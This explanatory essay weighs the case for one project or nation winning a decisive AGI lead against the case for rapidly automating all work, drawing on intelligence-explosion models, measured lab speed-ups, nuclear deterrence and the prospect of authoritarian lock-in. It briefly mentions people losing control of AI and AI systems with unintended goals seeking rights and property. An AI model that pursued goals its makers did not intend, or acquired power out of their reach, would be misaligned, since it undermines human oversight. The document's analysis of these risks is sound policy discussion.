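# Winning a decisive lead with AGI and automating all work quickly: the arguments for and against

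## Two proposals and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does at least as well as the most competent people at nearly all cognitive tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build it, and the heads of all three have said they expect it, or something close to it, soon. That prospect has started an argument about who should build AGI first and how quickly machines should take over human work. Two proposals stand out in the argument, and people often treat them as one.

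One proposal is to win a decisive lead, which means that the leading project (the company, state programme or coalition closest to building AGI) should get there first and use the advantage to set the terms for everyone else. Most advocates want the United States to win and fear that otherwise China will. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects examples from American policy. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the government's AI Action Plan of 2025 calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting AGI before authoritarian states do. Amodei has since asked the industry to slow down so that safety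 work can catch up, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

The other proposal is to automate all human work as soon as possible. Its supporters point to economic growth, cures for disease and perhaps a slowing of ageing, and argue that benefits this large should come sooner. Who builds the machines first matters much less. A hundred firms in thirty countries could carry out the programme without any one dominating the rest.

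The two proposals are logically independent. A government could rush to AGI to strengthen its defences and then hold back civilian automation to protect jobs. Someone else could want every job automated but fear a single winner above all. The proposals also fail for different reasons. If AGI gives nobody lasting dominance, the case for a decisive lead loses most of its force, because the losers can catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count such a contest as a race, because a race needs a finishing line and "there is no GDP race". The case for fast automation would be unaffected. It would be seriously weakened if automation left most people poorer, but even then a state afraid of conquest would still want the lead.

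### What the machines can do

Definitions of AGI vary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for systems that can automate most tasks people perform. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require a system at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A system that could do bookkeeping, answer letters and write routine software, but could not lead a research group, might meet the first definition but not the second. The definition given at the start is close to the second. An AGI in this sense would be a single system that could, for example, do the work of a leading mathematician, an appeal lawyer and a hospital director, each as well as the best people in those jobs.

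Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. Chess programs are already that much better than grandmasters, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have the same advantage in weapons design, persuasion, molecular biology and corporate strategy.

No public model meets the strict definition of AGI as of late 2026, but progress is fast, and fastest in the work of building more AI. METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks a "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes with 50% success. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. *Measurements for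 understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Leading means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. The share had been under 1% in February, and in August Claude did none of the measured tasks with complete autonomy. Claude models did the rating, so the exact percentage should be treated with some caution. Results outside software are more uneven. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its own employees.

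An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. An early case may be under way at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and staff interviews, concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

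A doubling may sound modest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much extra research labour it implies:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The growth rates of the two therefore add up. If they had been equal, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, doubling the total would require algorithmic progress to triple. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
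2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model that Cotra uses, the rate of discovery varies with the square root of labour × experimental computing power. With computing power held fixed, a rate two to three times higher needs four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the extra labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. That brings the estimate to roughly ten times.

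Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the square root. But it is close to the figure of about twelve that Anthropic staff informally give for their own speed-up.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort and so produces better AI. The loop becomes an explosion only if it keeps speeding up even when the stock of computing hardware stays the same. Davidson took the findings at Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but as only moderate evidence for an explosion, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

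Full automation is broader than any of this, because it means that machines can do every job at lower cost than people. If an AGI could handle a hotel's bookings, accounts and complaints but no affordable robot could make the beds, the hotel would have AGI without full automation. A robot that made beds perfectly at three times a cleaner's wage would not count. Time horizons are a poor guide to how near full automation is, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading them that way. The tasks used to measure them come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. The human times come from people new to the task, who are slower than an employee who knows the project.

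### What a winner would have

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. Being richer or better armed than everyone else is not enough, since a weaker state with nuclear missiles can still deter a stronger one. Amadori and colleagues take an example from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in which a country's robot factories build thousands of interceptors for every missile a rival owns. The rival's deterrent would then be useless, and its government would have to accept whatever terms it was offered.

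Bostrom's other term, singleton, describes a world order in which one decision-making agency stands at the top and no rival can challenge it. A world government that could enforce its laws in every country would be a singleton, whether it was a democracy or a tyranny. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might decline to use it, in which case no singleton would form. A singleton could also form without any state having such an advantage, for example if the great powers set up a common authority by treaty.

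Racing means making the speed of one's own AI development the first priority in order to reach AGI before others. The Manhattan-style programme that the congressional commission recommended would be an example. A company that would build at the same pace without competitors is not racing. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the racing view implies that a racer should reject any rule that slows its own frontier work and try to slow everyone else's, unless some stronger reason overrides this. They cite OpenAI's objection to certain copyright rules, which the company said would damage America's chances against China.

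Broad diffusion is the spread of access to advanced AI, and its use, across many firms, states and people. For example, if a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), a clinic in Nairobi and a shipping firm in Oslo can each run a copy on their own machines, and the developer cannot easily take those copies back.

### How fast, and how concentrated

Two questions help distinguish most of the positions in this debate: how fast AI should or will transform the world, and how concentrated control over it should or will be.

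| Position | How fast? | How concentrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Fast. AGI could arrive by 2027, and the United States should get there first | Concentrated, in a coalition of democracies under American leadership |
| The founders of Mechanize | Fast. All work should be automated as soon as possible | No single winner needed |
| Writers who favour a pivotal act | Fast enough for the right project to be first; no need for speed afterwards | Concentrated, so that one project can stop the others |
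| Narayanan and Kapoor | Slow | Dispersed |

Mechanize is a start-up that aims to automate all work. One of its founders, Matthew Barnett, thinks it more likely than not that no individual AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. That claim is about an AI acting alone and doesn't cover a state armed with AI. Barnett expects AI systems, including those with goals their makers did not intend, to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade within existing institutions. He and Aschenbrenner both want to move fast, but an economy full of competing systems that own property and sign contracts is very different from the single victor Aschenbrenner has in mind.

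A pivotal act is a single action by the first holder of very powerful AI that permanently prevents others from causing an AI catastrophe. People who favour one want power concentrated for that narrow purpose, and speed matters to them only until the act, because a project that has stopped all its rivals can then take as long as it likes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with Aschenbrenner about both speed and concentration, since they expect AI to change the world gradually and through the work of many people and organisations.

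Both the table and the debate mix forecasts with aims. Narayanan and Kapoor's "slow" is mainly a prediction, while Mechanize's "fast" is also an aim. Amadori and colleagues sort people by prediction alone, into three camps. Holders of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with superintelligence to overpower all others. Holders of the "extinction doctrine" agree about the power and pace of AI but expect people to lose control of it. The "replacement doctrine" covers everyone who expects AI to take over much human work without giving any one actor military supremacy or ending civilisation. These camps are useful for comparing expectations but poor for comparing proposals. Barnett would probably fall in the replacement camp with Narayanan and Kapoor, but he disagrees with them about nearly everything a government would have to decide.

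### Possible, self-interested, desirable

The case for a decisive lead also needs to be separated into three claims that its supporters tend to state together: that an actor could gain dominance through AGI, that trying to do so is in that actor's interest, and that its success would be good for the world. Any of these claims can be true even if the next one is false.

If a dictator could use AGI to subdue every other country and would live more safely afterwards, the attempt would serve the dictator, but the outcome would be a disaster for almost everyone else. If a democracy could do the same and would rule gently, its victory might be good for the world. The attempt would still be a mistake if its rivals, seeing it pull ahead, would bomb its data centres and start a war.

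Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish these claims. On their account, the racing view typically rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while competitors do not gets a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and somebody else is already racing or is likely to. The first two concern what is possible. Together with the other two, they form an argument from national self-interest, which does not appeal to the good of humanity. The moral argument needs a further premise, that a particular actor's victory would be much better for the world, perhaps because liberal democracies are less likely to abuse such power. They grant all four assumptions but argue that racing would still be against a nation's interest.

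Aschenbrenner's best-known lines make different kinds of claims, and a reader can quickly slide from one to another. "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage" is a statement about what is possible. Two sentences later, he writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", which appeals to the interest of democracies and, through the word "free", to everybody's sense of what is worth saving. Even that interest is ambiguous, because those who run the winning project might benefit greatly from a victory that left their fellow citizens with less power than before.

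## How a lead in AI could become dominance over every rival

A lead in AI becomes dominance over the world only if several things happen. One project gets ahead, and its AI systems take over research and speed it up. Some of the faster research goes into weapons and factories, and the factories produce forces that no rival can match. The owner of those forces must then be able to make everyone else obey. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the reasoning behind the middle steps, which is that large groups of AGI systems could do most labour and greatly speed up growth and invention, and that a state with a massive economic and technological advantage can turn it into a military one.

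### What a head start is worth

If AI makes research s times faster than it would be with people alone, a lead of L months over a rival on the same path is worth s × L months of human-only progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the example of s = 10, or a decade of human-only progress every year. At that speed, a two-year lead is worth 20 years of human-only progress, but a two-month lead is worth only 20 months.

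| Lead over the rival | Worth at s = 2 | Worth at s = 10 | Worth at s = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | 20 months | 8 years |
| 4 months | 8 months | 3 years | 17 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 20 years | 100 years |

A common guess for s is ten. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is much smaller, corresponding to an s of about 2. It also applies to AI research, where experiments run on computers. Research on submarines or explosives needs physical tests, which AI can't speed up as easily.

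The advantage grows if s keeps rising. If s starts at 10 and doubles every six months, a two-year lead contains six months each at 10, 20, 40 and 80 times normal speed, which add up to 900 months, or 75 years, of normal progress. Once s has reached 80, even a rival two months behind on the calendar is more than 13 years behind in technology. This is why Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness* (2024), thinks that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in a fast intelligence explosion, in which a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones.

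Copying shrinks a lead. If spies deliver every advance after one month, the real lead is one month, however long it took to build up, and at s = 10 that equals ten months of progress at normal speed. Theft of a model's weights could be worse for the leader, because the thief gets a working AI researcher. Aschenbrenner expected China to steal weights unless American companies greatly improved their security. He also thought China might build bigger computing clusters, since in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. If a rival 20 months of progress behind began to work at 12 times normal speed while the leader stayed at 10, it would gain two months of progress on the leader every month and catch up in ten months.

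It is hard to predict how much will leak. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, expects the opposite, because once AI systems do all the research, no human employee will know the secrets and no human spy can join the team. Guarding the systems might also be easier than keeping a whole industry of people quiet. That seems plausible for a project far into an intelligence explosion, but the theft that matters most could come earlier, while hundreds of people still have access.

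### How far behind the followers are

Outsiders cannot compare AI companies' best internal systems. The closest substitute is the delay between the release of a closed model and that of an equally good model with published weights. The best open-weight model is Chinese, so this delay also roughly indicates the gap between American and Chinese developers.

The leaders are a few months ahead, judging by how long open-weight models take to match closed models' scores. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each major open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship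 models trailed by two to six months at release, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days).

Other measurements mostly agree. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its capabilities index. Its data suggest that open-weight models were a fair stand-in for Chinese ones in the spring of 2026, since Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max preview scored slightly lower than Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released the same day. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on task length to estimate a lag of 4.4 months. It calculates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long, assuming that task length doubles every 5.5 months. With METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.3 times as long, so the gap in capability would be larger even though the lag in months had not changed.

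Hacking matters more here than most skills because it can be used as a weapon without manufacturing anything. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models and found them level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag at the upper end of the newer range for a later Chinese model, GLM-5.3.

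These figures may understate the lead. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may also have better models than they release, as Raschka points out, although that is true of the followers too.

If research speeds up tenfold (s = 10), a four-month lead is worth about three years of progress. For the lead to be worth 20 years, research would have to speed up sixtyfold. Anyone who expects the current leaders to gain dominance must assume that their lead will grow a great deal or that research will speed up far more than tenfold.

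### Whether research can keep speeding up

Values of s as high as 60 usually come from models of an intelligence explosion. Ord explains the standard one. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research labour that a fixed stock of computers can supply. Then:

rate of increase of A = k × A^r

Here k is a constant. If r equals 1, A grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, growth accelerates until A becomes infinite at a definite date, called a singularity. When AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed, r = 1 + λ − β. The term λ measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time, and it is at most 1 because some duplicate each other's efforts. The term β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

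Cotra's square-root assumption corresponds to λ = 0.5. If β is 0.3, r is 1.2 and growth is explosive, meaning faster than exponential. If β is 0.7, r is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. If a rival follows the same curve a fixed time behind, the ratio between leader and follower keeps growing when r is above 1, stays the same when r is exactly 1, and gradually falls toward 1 when r is below 1.

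The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth can accelerate for long. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* sets out two of his objections. First, the number of transistors on a chip has risen 33-million-fold in 50 years, but computers have not become 33 million times more intelligent. Second, he disputes an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made an enormous difference to what they could design, since Turing could design computers and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that a single example is little evidence that the pattern would continue at every higher level of ability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites him in calling sustained growth with r above 1 a strong assumption.

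The reply to Chalmers seems right. The hardware objection is weaker, because we have no unit of intelligence that would let us say one machine is a million times more intelligent than another. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks linear on the usual rating scale but exponential when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Showing that ideas get harder to find is also not enough, because in the model above the supply of AI researchers grows too, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

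Ord's own doubts start from generation time, his term for how long it takes to get from one AI system to a better one. In an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. This works only if generations can become arbitrarily short. If each takes at least three months, for example, at most four fit into a year, and A stays finite however much each one adds. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while. Ord thinks it more likely that generation time falls to some minimum, after which growth settles into a fast exponential and later levels off.

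A survey of the field, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), adds that a large gain in one generation of AI need not make the next quicker to develop, partly because checking each new system may require more and more resources. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes self-sustaining acceleration from a mathematical explosion, which people often confuse. AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no extra human labour or computing power, yet never approach the infinite growth of a mathematical explosion.

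A lead can also be measured by the number of generations it spans. Ord's examples of generation time range from seconds for changes to the software around a model, to months for a better way of training one, to decades for a new method of making chips. A project two months ahead could make many such software changes before its rival caught up, but if a new model takes three months to train, the project is less than one model ahead.

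Whether a lead lasts also depends on what limits AI progress. Ord lists several possible limits, including the available training data, the physics of silicon chips and the energy of a single star. If every project hits the same limit, the follower reaches it a few months after the leader and the advantage disappears, unless the leader has already used it. If the limit depends on how much hardware a project owns, the richer side could stay ahead permanently.

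Ord warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a mathematical explosion. He also thinks AI could be dangerous without one, since a steady tenfold speed-up would be enough.

### From a design to an army

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that technology can decide a war is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops were dug in, so an attacker would normally need three to five times as many. The American-led coalition barely matched Iraq in numbers, but by his estimate it was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

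He concludes that a lead of "a year or two or three" on superintelligence could be just as decisive. The arithmetic roughly supports this. He expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, which means an s of just over 10. A lead of two to three years would then equal the coalition's 20 to 30 years, and a one-year lead would equal about half of that.

But an AI project's lead would at first consist of designs, whereas the coalition had weapons that its crews had already trained with. Suppose that a new weapon normally takes ten years, five for research and five for building factories, testing the product and training people to use it. If AI makes only the research ten times faster, the total falls to five and a half years. The whole process is then about 1.8 times faster, so a two-year lead is worth about three and a half years, rather than the 20 it would be worth if every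 step were ten times faster. If robots also made the other steps three times faster, the lead would be worth about nine years. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to build more robot factories, which would raise the figure further, but only after the first ones had been built.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND Corporation and Perry World House, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon writes that even a brilliant plan for drone swarms has to be carried out in factories and military units. This takes thousands of small decisions, made by people who want different things and know things that nobody else does. Fearon suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whichever country uses AGI to make its arms industry radically more efficient, and that this depends more on the quality of its government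 than on its AI.

A short lead also leaves little time for manufacturing. A rival two months behind will have the same designs in two months, which is hardly enough time to equip a factory. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of months could be enough, but his examples are weapons that need less manufacturing: hacking that shuts down older militaries, small drone swarms that threaten a country's leaders and their families, and engineered diseases. For the shortest leads, dominance therefore depends largely on whether such an attack could disable a major power before it could strike back.

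### A rival with nuclear weapons

Unlike Iraq in 1991, China and Russia have nuclear weapons, and Aschenbrenner accepts that dominance over them requires a way to disarm them. He suggests that better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles, and that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip across the border and sabotage the arsenal. Missile defence could then stop any missiles that were left.

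Fearon does not believe that any of this would work reliably, even with superintelligence. He starts from Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, it could not have held out against a determined great power without an ally, but today its arsenal makes it quite safe from invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has been unable to make North Korea give up its own.

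To escape this situation, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every weapon at once, including submarines, mobile launchers, bombers in the air and bombs in deep bunkers. This would take thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse at full scale. The defender can add decoys cheaply. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data may be a computational problem too hard for any machine. Hacking the command system might disable the weapons for a time, but the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government before the other side repaired the damage. The defender can also disconnect the system from outside networks and send orders with printed tables of random codes.

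Missile defence also has to be almost perfect. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders stopped "99%". If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the 1% that got through would have caused three nuclear explosions. If each interception succeeded or failed independently, a system that stopped 99% of missiles on average would stop all 300 only about one time in twenty. It would have to stop nearly 99.8% on average to have an even chance of stopping them all.

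A state that no longer trusts its missiles has other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances, apparently in part because of American missile defence. Fearon also mentions small devices smuggled in along drug routes, weapons hidden on the seabed and missile submarines moved into large lakes, where enemy vessels can't follow. The one exception he allows is an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders or officers, which would defeat all of these measures. But he thinks nuclear weapons might then not even be among our five biggest problems.

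The weakness of this reply is that the target may not have time to respond. Decoys and airborne bombers are available quickly, but new submarines and torpedoes take years. A government two years behind a rival that works at ten times normal speed might not understand what it had to defend against. Fearon grants that AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against an unchanged arsenal, and he relies on the target to adapt. But the attacker has to be confident that the strike will work, and a leader who expects to lose even two or three cities has a strong reason not to try. On present evidence, a large, well-hidden arsenal would probably survive a rival's lead of a few months, but a small one would be much less secure against a lead of several years. Even if such a strike were impossible, fear of it might tempt a government to attack first.

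Nuclear weapons also protect only some of a country's interests. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue can win even if its army is weaker. A government will accept a very high risk for its own survival but not for a distant island, so a leader in AI might still win many smaller disputes. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and most of the others could at best count on help from a nuclear ally. A country could dominate every state without nuclear weapons and still lack a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, as long as one rival could destroy its cities.

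### Outgrowing everyone else

A nuclear arsenal can deter an invasion but can't stop another country's economy from growing. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which its author calls speculative and tentative, asks whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

The argument rests on the difference between exponential and faster-than-exponential growth. If two countries both grow by 3% a year, their relative sizes stay the same. But after AGI, growth rates might themselves rise, because machines would build more machines and invent better ones. A country that was ahead would then grow faster than those behind it. Forethought calculates that if this went on for long enough, the leader could end up with more than 99% of world output, though only if it tried hard.

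If the rest of the world starts at the same size as the leader and follows the same growth path after a delay, the leader's output will exceed everyone else's by the factor it grows during that delay. To pass 99% of world output, the leader must therefore grow 99-fold in that time. With a two-year lead, its output would have to grow about tenfold each year. Aschenbrenner forecasts growth in the "10s of percent a year", which is far too slow. At 30% a year, a two-year lead would make the leader 1.7 times as large as everyone else together, or 63% of the world economy. His prediction that the leaders' output would "trounce" that of the countries behind within a decade makes more sense if those countries fail to automate at all. Ten years at 30% against ten years at 3% would then give a tenfold advantage.

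An ordinary market economy would also lose much of its lead, which may help explain why the leader would have to try hard. Firms sell machines abroad and license their designs, and investors put factories where land and energy are cheap. To outgrow the world, a government would have to restrict much of this trade for years. Other countries would see this happening and might use force to stop it, a possibility that Forethought's analysis sets aside. The commenter on LessWrong thinks that even a small nation could outgrow everyone with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided that nobody attacks it or imposes a very strong trade embargo.

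On Fearon's account, a leader with 99% of world output still could not conquer even North Korea. The other nuclear powers could keep their territory and their governments. But they would have little influence over anything outside their borders, such as who used the resources of the oceans and space, and their share of world output would keep shrinking without any act they could treat as a reason for war.

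### Making others obey

Overwhelming strength does not guarantee obedience. In a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. Similarly, the Gulf War coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 100 hours, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

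The gap is even wider between modern states and the people of North Sentinel, a small group living with Stone Age technology on an island in the Bay of Bengal. They have responded violently to attempts at contact, and nobody has imposed terms on them. Mateusz admits that outsiders have not tried very hard because they have little to gain there. A state would try much harder in a contest over the future of the world, so the example is a poor guide to such a contest.

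AI might also remove the main reason occupations fail, which is that foreign soldiers are expensive, they get killed, and voters at home want them back. Aschenbrenner describes how a dictator could use millions of robotic police, surveillance of everybody, and AI systems that check each citizen for signs of dissent in his own country. An occupying power could use the same machines abroad, and then the American experience in Afghanistan would be a poor guide to what a future occupier could achieve.

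Mateusz also raises a problem that better machines do not solve. Advocates of a decisive lead want a country to impose its values by morally acceptable means, which is harder than winning a war. The United States could have destroyed North Sentinel at any time in the last century, but it could not have made the islanders into willing citizens. A lead might be long enough for a government that is prepared to kill or imprison millions but too short for one that is not.

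## The argument that democracies should reach superintelligence first

Most people who want a decisive lead want a democracy to have it. They usually accept that so much power would be dangerous in anyone's hands, but they expect somebody to get it anyway. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence will give some government, company or coalition a decisive strategic advantage.
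2. An authoritarian winner could make its rule permanent and force its will on other countries.
3. A democratic winner would use the same power with restraint.
4. So a democracy, or a coalition of democracies, should get there first.

The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that advocates often leave out. The winner must be able to control its own AI, and the attempt to win must not cause something worse, such as a war. The first premise, that somebody will win, is far from certain while American developers lead by only about four months. But if somebody is going to win, a great deal depends on how differently a democracy and a dictatorship would behave afterwards.

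### Win first, then offer a deal

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should lead an alliance of democracies to superintelligence, ideally about two years ahead of China. He asks AI companies to guard their secrets far better, build their computing clusters in America, and work with the military and the intelligence services. He hopes a long lead would leave time for safety work. He considers a treaty with China "fanciful" because either side could gain so much by breaking it.

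Once an American victory was certain, the United States would offer China a deal. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. The model is nuclear non-proliferation, under which countries got help with civilian nuclear power if they agreed not to build the bomb. Aschenbrenner expects China to accept because it would know it had lost. The United States would also have a reason to offer terms, since a cornered rival might attack.

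His case against the Chinese Communist Party rests on the party's record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and its aim of taking control of Taiwan. He admits he does not know what the party would do with superintelligence. The record is strong evidence of how it treats people under its control, but weaker evidence of how it would treat countries it does not control, such as Brazil or Kenya.

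Aschenbrenner writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, so he prefers democracy because it allows competition, experiments and the correction of mistakes, not because it has better values. This is a good reason to prefer democracy to dictatorship, but it also counts against any single winner, because several independent powers can try different things and learn from each other's errors. The promise of non-interference is meant to preserve some of that variety.

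### A coalition that grows

Amodei made a different proposal in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI with every country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining opponents would become isolated, until they were better off taking the offer than competing. Amodei hopes this would lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

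Aschenbrenner's plan would leave China's government in place, whereas Amodei hopes that authoritarian governments will eventually lose power. Amodei's plan offers more to people who live under dictatorships, but it gives their rulers less reason to accept a deal.

Anthropic's later statements are more modest. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said that the country that leads in AI "will shape the 21st-century global order". In a policy paper of May 2026, Anthropic wrote that democracies "must lead" so that they can shape the rules and norms for AI, and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage in computing power. This aim does not require a decisive strategic advantage, because a country can greatly influence rules and norms without being able to dominate anyone.

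### The case in Washington

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024. It asked Congress to let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which moves an order ahead of others in a factory's queue.

Two months later the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, sent Donald Trump's transition team a more detailed plan. The stated goal of the AGI memo in its *Memos to the President* is American dominance "for the next century". The memo proposes several "moonshot" programmes at once, on the grounds that AGI depends on more than hardware and several attempts would be affordable. One would be a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington,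 under a general. The National Security Council would also prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" hostile AGI systems. According to the memo, private investment in AI in 2023 was almost nine times higher in the United States than in China, but China generated twice as much electricity and had two national institutes openly pursuing AGI.

The AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, predicts instead that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. To build that ecosystem, it proposes lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres, and exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies. It also encourages American developers to publish model weights. That would help to win customers and set standards, but it would make a monopoly on superintelligence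 harder to keep. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on secrecy to protect such a monopoly.

All three documents argue mainly from American interests and say little about how the United States should treat other countries after winning. They are also vague about what winning means. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American policy to a fear that China would reach AGI first and use it to gain "unspecified advantages". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that one country could have the best model while another has more AI working in its factories, hospitals and vehicles, and neither would clearly be winning. The gap that matters for security is one that changes what a country can do to its rival, such as launching a cyberattack that the rival can neither detect nor repair.

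### Can authoritarian rule become permanent?

Dictatorships have usually ended because of a coup, a revolt, a lost war or a struggle over the succession. Most of these depend on people disobeying, such as soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd or a general who changes sides. Aschenbrenner's robotic police would never do either, and AI systems that read everyone's messages could find people planning a revolt before they had organised it. If the dictator also had a decisive strategic advantage, no foreign army could remove the regime.

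A dictatorship can be permanent for practical purposes even if it could still fall. As an illustration, a dictatorship with a 5% chance of falling each year has about a 0.6% chance of surviving a century (0.95^100). If AI removed enough of the remaining ways it could fall to cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, that chance would rise to about 90%.

Succession is the hardest cause of regime collapse for AI to remove. A dictator eventually dies, and someone else must then take control of the machines that obeyed him. Rival heirs might each control some of them. A dictator could program the machines to obey a chosen successor, but would have to trust whoever maintained the programs, at least until AI could do that too. No state has yet had such tools, so the claim that they would make a regime permanent is a forecast, though a plausible one, because AI would weaken several of the usual causes of collapse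 at the same time.

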